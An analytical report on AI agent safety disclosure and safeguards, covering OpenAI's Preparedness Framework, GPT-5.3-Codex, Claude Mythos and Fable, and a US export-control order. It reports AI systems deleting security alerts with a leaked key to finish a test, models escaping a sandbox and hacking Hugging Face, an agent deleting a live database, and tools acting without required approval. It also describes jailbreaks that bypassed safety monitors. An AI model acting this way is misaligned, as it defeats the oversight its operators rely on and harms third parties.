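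Blame is harder to assign when the vendor and the customer each control part of an agent. Suppose an accounts department builds an agent that reads invoices and schedules payments, and leaves an optional filter for hidden instructions switched off. If a forged invoice then redirects a payment, the vendor can say that the customer chose the settings, and the customer can answer that it had no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product that neither side fully controls.

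It makes sense to let customers configure safeguards, partly because a vendor can't know whether deleting 500 records would be a disaster or what the customer wanted. Enterprise agents also tend to have a narrower range of actions than other agents. Breeze, for example, works mostly inside a company's own databases. This limits the harm it can do outside the company, so a missing sandbox may matter less than it would for a browser agent.

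OpenAI presents both ChatGPT Agent and AgentKit as ways to get work done, but their safeguards differ. ChatGPT Agent runs on an isolated virtual computer, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, and has its own system card. AgentKit mostly offers optional modules. Because the two products share a developer and a framing, neither factor easily explains the difference. A more likely reason is that AgentKit's customers design the final product themselves.

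### What Claude Code's full score means

Safety disclosure varied far more among chat products than between the product types. The average chat product had information in 4.5 of the eight safety fields, and the average enterprise product in 2.7. Claude Code, a chat product that Anthropic advertises as a tool for programmers, was the only product with information in all eight. Two other chat products, Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer, each had information in one.

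Claude Code's score is less impressive than it looks. Four of its eight entries refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on, and its entry for known incidents is a cyber-espionage campaign. Manus's only filled safety field was evidently also the one for known incidents, since Manus was among the eight products with reported incidents or security concerns. Because this field records problems, it may be empty simply because nothing has gone wrong.

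This flaw probably doesn't explain the gap between product types. If the 22 products without reported incidents were all counted as missing the incident field, then without that field, 65% of the remaining fields are empty for enterprise products, 60% for browser agents and 39% for chat products.

### Why the Index can't test the claim

Differences between developers are a more serious rival explanation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish some of the most extensive safety reports, made seven of the 12 chat products but only two of the 13 enterprise products. If, for illustration, these three companies left 30% of the safety fields empty for each of their products and all other developers left 65% empty, chat products would be missing 45% of their fields, browser agents 58% and enterprise products 60%. That is close to the real pattern, even though product type has no effect in this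 example.

Size alone probably doesn't set these companies apart, because IBM, SAP and Salesforce are large too. The companies that train models developed the habit of publishing system cards, while enterprise vendors mostly build on other companies' models. A vendor may assume that the model's developer has already dealt with the dangers.

The Index also has no comparison group. Developers advertised the 30 products for research, automating business processes, and tasks such as filling in forms and booking, none of which presents the agent as a danger. Without a rate for agents introduced as risks, we can't tell whether 56% is high, so the Index doesn't support even the association claim. It does show that disclosure varies widely among products with broadly similar framing, and something other than framing has to explain that variation.

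### Newer surveys of actual controls

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the controls in 21 agents as of April. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could access, 15 asked for approval while working, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Controls were therefore common in productivity tools, but all three depend on the user.

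Such controls can weaken as people use them. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that products have no systematic way to narrow them again. Settings can also be too broad from the start. In a July 2025 case cited in the paper, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database because its sandbox settings gave it access to real data during development work.

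For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode all relied at least partly on asking the user for permission. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode. They found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required. Yet ChatGPT Agent is one of the four products in the Index with its own system card, so thorough disclosure did not guarantee users much control.

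They also found that Claude sometimes used a tool without asking, even when they had set that tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot. In one test it created an email draft, and the log recorded that no approval was required. A draft does little harm, but a researcher who relied on the settings page would have recorded a stricter control than the one users had. The study covers only two companies, and their products change quickly.

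Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of 11 agents, nearly all of them for coding. The 11 include tools such as Aider and OpenHands, which Staufer and colleagues had considered and left out. The table shows the controls that Barbaste and colleagues found in five of the 11 agents in July 2026.

| Agent | Controls in the source code |
|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Built-in sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows; rules for which commands can run |
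| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Layered permission checks; sandbox optional |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | No sandbox of its own; blocks a short list of catastrophic commands even if the user turns approvals off |
| OpenCode | No sandbox; allows most actions inside the project folder without asking |
| Pi | No sandbox; tools run with all of the user's permissions |

These agents do similar work for similar users, and their developers introduced them in much the same way, but their controls range from a sandbox on three operating systems to almost nothing. Presenting agents as productivity tools evidently doesn't lead to a consistent level of protection. Program size doesn't explain the differences either, since Hermes is among the largest programs that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

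Some of the variation among the agents reflects disagreement about what makes users safer. Pi's developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and leave users to add their own isolation. That may suit a programmer who already runs risky software on a separate machine, but one who installs Pi on a work laptop without reading its security documentation gets very little protection.

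## OpenAI's agents and its capability ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, covers the most serious dangers. It is supposed to match an agent's safeguards to its measured abilities, however the company describes the product. If it works as intended, a coding tool that proves good at hacking gets strong protection against hackers, even though OpenAI sells it as a way to write software faster.

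### What the ratings trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2 of the policy, dated April 15, 2025. It is about "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it tests before each major release, if the risk meets five criteria:

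- There is a plausible way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Version 2 has three tracked categories, each with two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and a model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented one.

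| Category | High: the model can... | Safeguards required at High | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully help a novice create a known threat | Security controls; protection against misuse before release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls; protection against misuse before release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
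| AI self-improvement | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automate AI research |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of version 2, points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or escaping from a sandbox. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

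OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, using a version that rarely refuses requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board can reverse that decision.

The thresholds do not depend on a product's advertised purpose. This partly solves the problem, described in Section 1, of developers never testing office software for hacking ability. But OpenAI may still relax its own requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

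### Two productivity agents rated High

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a way to get work done. It was the first system the company released with a High rating in biology, a threshold OpenAI had said a month earlier that its models were approaching. OpenAI added automated monitoring to keep the agent from helping anyone make a biological weapon. That danger has little to do with filling in forms or making purchases, so the way OpenAI introduced the agent can't explain this safeguard.

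The framework doesn't cover more ordinary harms, such as an agent reading the wrong email. In Michael and Roesner's tests, ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail without approval. A product can therefore have strong safeguards against catastrophe but weak ones against everyday mistakes.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) introduces it as the company's most capable coding agent, which a user can direct "much like a colleague". It was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025, OpenAI had rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported a similar warning in December.

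OpenAI used three tests of GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. In the first, the model solved professional-level puzzles from security competitions. In the second, it had to find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their code. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The third, called Cyber Range, simulated whole computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

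In one network scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attack challenges, and it failed them all. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

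This is close to the counterexample in Section 1, a productivity tool that launches with extra controls because its developer's tests pointed to a danger. OpenAI also warned about hacking when it launched the model, so the framing was mixed. But the rating explains both the warning and the safeguards, while the warning alone would not explain why the safeguards appeared with this model and not with GPT-5.2-Codex.

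### How OpenAI limited hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex

Many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a defender or an attacker. OpenAI therefore trained the model to respond differently to three groups of requests. The model helps fully with low-risk dual-use work, such as educational questions. For high-risk work, such as complex attack techniques, it gives as much help as it can without the dangerous details. It refuses clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system.

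Two further models monitor the conversation. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model assigns it to one of the risk groups. OpenAI can then block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or flag the account for investigation. If an account keeps causing concern, OpenAI can remove its access to the strongest hacking abilities or ban it.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught about 89% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24% of the answers it flagged belonged in the high-risk or harmful groups. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers. The false alarms take up investigators' time, which could delay them in finding a real attacker.

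The last safeguard was a new access control, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Security workers who proved their identity could keep access to high-risk abilities. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only version of the programme, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. The programme later grew into the three levels of access to GPT-5.5.

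Trusted Access restricted far fewer people than its name suggests. Anyone who logged in had the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities by default, and only frequent users of the high-risk ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI wanted to reduce "friction" for people doing legitimate work, the same word it had used in 2022 when it stopped registering GPT-3 applications. Under the High rating, OpenAI had to protect against misuse but could choose among refusals, monitoring and access limits. It chose a combination that most programmers would seldom notice. Presenting the model as a productivity tool may have influenced that choice, but a company selling a coding tool to millions of people would have a commercial reason to make it anyway.

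Outside testers got past some of these safeguards. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to produce forbidden answers, and found six that completely bypassed the monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when testers could make up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI released the model anyway because other safeguards remained and it expected to detect people who used such methods.

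OpenAI handled risks below the level of severe harm separately. By default, Codex works in a sandbox without network access, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to undo changes that a user makes while the model is working. The online version of Codex originally had no internet access, but OpenAI later let users turn it on for each project because they had asked for more flexibility. Customers could therefore loosen this safeguard because it got in the way of their work.

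### The Midas Project's allegation

Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. If so, OpenAI might also have broken SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

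OpenAI denied this, saying that its framework required the safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

Each side has some support in the text. The table's list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity, with no exception for models that lack autonomy. But the next column, which describes the risk, mentions long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear and OpenAI should have changed its policy before the release if it disagreed with the policy. The critics' reading is more natural, since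 a company normally expects people to follow a requirement as written.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of skill. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The system card does report one sign of such autonomy: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours, although the centre's own experts took part in the testing.

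OpenAI had some protection in place, since it had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months. But it checked activity only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate as a formal safeguard against a misaligned model.

The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and the February allegation has had no known official outcome. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California sued OpenAI in November over a different event, a July cyberattack by the company's own models. The state accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*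 (2026). The lawsuit doesn't settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The first Critical rating

In the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted experts who thought the models met the framework's definition of Critical. The Midas Project's founder also repeated the February complaint, since these models had reportedly worked independently for days. But he acknowledged that the definition of Critical left room for doubt, because it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

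OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. An internal judgment about which activities were risky is a better explanation for this gap than product marketing, as the theory of technological frames would suggest. Marketing can't explain it, because one of the models was unreleased and neither was working for a customer.

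In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tighter security and a pause in any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checked. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given.

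Version 2 had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but the company seems not to have done so in time. In August it said it would "evolve" the framework, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines while the company worked on formal rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the practices in use by November, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring when employees use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Version 2 apparently remains the published framework, but many of OpenAI's current safeguards go beyond it.

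### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Before April 2025, the framework also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" in this category. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the old rules, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. A persuasion rating one level higher could therefore have held up a release.

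Version 2 removed both the persuasion category and that limit. OpenAI didn't have to drop the category to keep releasing models, although the timing may look suspicious. The new rules allow the company to release a High model with adequate safeguards, so it could have kept the category and added safeguards against manipulation.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies: restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which concern severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for showing where content came from.

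OpenAI did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Propaganda usually works gradually, so its harm may not be immediate, and it may not be net new, because governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021. But a harm also counts as net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost. If one person could cheaply hold a different persuasive conversation with each of a million voters, OpenAI could reasonably have counted that as new. The criteria require enough judgment that another company could have applied them and kept the category.

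Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The change does weaken one kind of institutional safeguard, because OpenAI has to test a model in each tracked category and show that its safeguards are sufficient before release. A ban on political campaigning depends much more on catching people after they break it. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex rates the model in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement but not in persuasion, so readers can't use it to follow how the ability to persuade is changing.

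Persuasion was also close to the danger OpenAI had emphasised in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2 partly because people might use it to write misleading news. Six years later, with far more capable models, OpenAI no longer treated this danger as a reason to hold back a release. Experience may justify some of that change, since OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that people misused GPT-2. But a company can evidently remove a capability's special safeguards by reclassifying it, even when the capability has not become weaker.

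### How descriptions can still affect ratings

ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex both got safeguards that their descriptions as productivity tools would not suggest. So once OpenAI tracks a capability, the way it introduces a product seems to have much less influence on whether the product gets safeguards. Framing is more likely to influence safeguards earlier, when the company decides which dangers to track and how severe they must be.

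Those decisions leave out many of the most common problems with coding tools. Khlaaf and colleagues had ranked insecure code above weapons development because they counted probability as well as severity. The Preparedness Framework instead sets a minimum severity. An agent that regularly wrote insecure code or deleted customers' files could cause a lot of damage in total without reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

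A developer can also use a product's description to avoid a threshold it has already set. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI's policy ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

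This is some of the most direct evidence that productivity framing can weaken a control. xAI had the test result and a clear rule, yet it cited the product's purpose to justify an exception. The company may have wanted to release the model anyway and used that purpose as an excuse, but it could do so only because it could interpret its own rule. OpenAI made a milder version of the same argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. It said tests of harmful conversation did not reflect the real risks of a coding model, but it still ran them and published the results.

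Gallagher argues that companies should not write the standards they judge themselves by, and suggests that independent experts write them under government supervision, as they do for financial accounting in the United States. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to set the best standards. Independent experts would still have to decide whether to include harms such as persuasion or a coding agent's dishonesty, but unlike the companies, they would not have a product waiting for release.

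## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that could sometimes complete a whole simulated cyberattack by itself. Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as both a danger and a tool for defenders, and offered it to about 50 organisations. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 as a model for everyday work and released it to the public. In June, Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Anthropic withdrew both three days later because of a US government order.

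### A restricted model and a public one

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its strength at coding and reasoning. The company could therefore have introduced it as an unusually good coding model. Instead, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Anthropic had already used the model for several weeks to look for software flaws, and it had found thousands that the software's developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

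Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix such flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

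Sixteen days later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces it as a model for "complex, real-world work" such as writing code, researching online and creating spreadsheets. OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity but not Critical, partly because the model could not build a complete attack on widely used, well-defended software. The company kept the refusals and two-stage monitoring from GPT-5.3-Codex. It also extended the monitoring to block large-scale searches for flaws and attempts to combine several flaws in one attack, except for defenders verified through Trusted Access for Cyber.

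Anthropic relied mainly on access control, and OpenAI mainly on model-level safeguards. A criminal would probably need a job at a partner organisation or a stolen login to misuse Mythos Preview. The same criminal could open an account to use GPT-5.5, but misusing it would mean getting past the refusals and the monitor without being banned.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Anthropic's restriction on access to its model was therefore probably the stronger protection against criminals, but it also excluded nearly all the security staff who could have used the model for defence.

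### How similar the models were

AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview.

Ten runs are far too few to separate models this close. By a standard calculation, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 2 in 10 with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Two identical models that each succeeded 25% of the time would get different scores in about 79% of such comparisons. Even if one model succeeded half the time and another a fifth of the time, the weaker one would do at least as well in about 11% of comparisons.

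The published scores for GPT-5.5 vary by as much as that. OpenAI's system card gives 1 success in 10 on what appears to be the same simulation, Axios reported 2, and a later AISI post gives 3. Chance alone could easily explain the variation, though the versions or settings may have differed.

Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was better at hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs.

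Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the ranges overlap. Epoch AI said some early comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

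Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing's partners also spent much more looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

The two models were therefore only roughly similar, and a difference in skill may explain some of the difference in access. AISI's simulations also had no active defenders, and the institute said in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

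Anthropic also made its decision before GPT-5.5 came out. Axios reported that Anthropic had estimated another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Keeping a dangerous ability from the public makes more sense if no other company is about to offer it.

### One model with two names

Section 1 proposed comparing one model under two descriptions, and Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 allows that comparison. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 mainly for software engineering and office work. In one test, the payments company Stripe used it to update 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic presented Mythos 5 mainly as a tool for cyber defence, although it also described the model's work in drug design and genetics.

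Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic tells users whenever a classifier passes one of these requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the biology classifier to catch most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, because it wanted to release the model soon and planned to narrow the classifier later.

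The cybersecurity classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin", because someone who gets past the edge of the classifier will probably reach only this harmless material. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. For example, if 40 of 1,000 sessions involve security or biology, and the classifiers trigger in 36 of those and none of the others, the overall rate is 3.6%. Security researchers and biologists would still lose access to the stronger model in 90% of their sessions on those topics.

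Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview and lifted its cybersecurity safeguards for them. It planned to lift the biology safeguards, but not the cybersecurity ones, for a small, separate group of researchers. It also required users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers, to accept 30 days of data retention so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

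| Model | Main framing | Who could use it at launch | Main limits on hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | A danger, and a tool for defence | About 50 organisations | Restricted access |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | A tool for work | General public | Refusals, monitoring and account bans; fewer blocks for verified defenders |
| Fable 5 (June) | A tool for work, with a warning about misuse | General public | Classifiers that pass requests to a weaker model |
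| Mythos 5 (June) | A tool for defence | Existing Glasswing partners | Restricted access; cybersecurity safeguards lifted |

Whether Fable 5 or Mythos 5 has the weaker safeguards depends on the threat. Fable 5's classifiers offer some protection against a member of the public who wants help with a cyberattack, but that person cannot use Mythos 5 at all. A dishonest employee at a partner organisation would find Mythos 5 far more useful than Fable 5. The classifiers also do nothing to stop an ordinary mistake, such as Fable 5 damaging a customer's code while updating it.

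Fable 5 counts against the idea that presenting AI as a productivity tool leads to weak safeguards. It was a product for everyday work, but Anthropic called its safeguards the strongest the company had ever applied to a model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Fable 5 needed these safeguards because so many people could use it.

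### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and later said the information came from a report by Amazon researchers. In the report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

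Anthropic argued that this was a minor problem. It tested several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the same exploit code. The company said that if everyone had to recall products over such narrow bypasses, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own assessment. Officials may also have worried that if one method got past Fable 5's classifiers, another might reach the model's more dangerous skills, which GPT-5.5 does not have to the same degree. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the answers in the report were not dangerous enough by themselves to justify treating Fable 5 differently from other models on sale.

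The order covered Mythos 5 even though the report concerned a safeguard on Fable 5. This makes some sense if the government was worried about foreign access to the underlying model, but less if it was worried only that Fable 5's classifiers had failed, because Mythos 5's users did not depend on the cybersecurity classifiers.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually cover goods, software or technical information that a company sends abroad. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving certain technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The legal dispute was over whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as an export.

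Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access probably isn't an export, because someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but never sees its weights or source code. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, because such access doesn't reveal how the technology works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside export rules.

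The department could answer that AI models are different because of distillation, in which a foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and use the answers to build a similar one. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. That is a strong reply, although distilling a model may be more practical than reconstructing a program's source code.

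The department also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreign nationals, and the letter did not explain what military intelligence work the models would help with. The department also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits the case better, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

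Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department fairly regularly sends companies private letters of this kind, for instance to restrict sales of computer chips to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rep. Liccardo's June 18 letter to the department, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the order as an apparently significant new use of export controls. On June 23, a legal technology company sued the government over the order, arguing among other things that access to the models was not an export.

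This episode partly fits the theory of securitization. Officials presented an AI system as a matter of national security and used a legal power in an unusual way to restrict it. But they relied on existing export rules rather than setting the law aside, and the order lasted less than three weeks.

### The terms of restoration

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use it (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quoted a passage that also cleared their foreign employees.

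Fable 5 stayed off the market for another four days. It was the version with more model-level safeguards, yet it was restricted longer, apparently because officials trusted a list of approved users more than classifiers. A researcher who measured only refusals would have expected Fable 5 to have the shorter restriction.

On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models. DW, a German broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had agreed to three terms:

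- Look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm.
- Cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- Report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The company therefore got its models back without a firm rule on when the government could remove them again.

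Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and to set aside computing power for government testing. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Because the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, the national security dispute left the product slightly worse at the work Anthropic was selling it for.

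Part of the dispute was over how serious a bypass must be before anyone should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began drafting a common scale. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would not have settled the legal question, but it might have helped both sides argue about something more specific than whether Fable 5 was safe.

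### The access tiers of October 2026

Anthropic then began to widen access to Mythos 5. In August, it added the model to Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model themselves. Claude Security customers see the flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack, and a person must approve every repair.

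On October 6, Anthropic replaced its two levels of access, one for the public and one for a small group of partners, with three. The table summarises the rules in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
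| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
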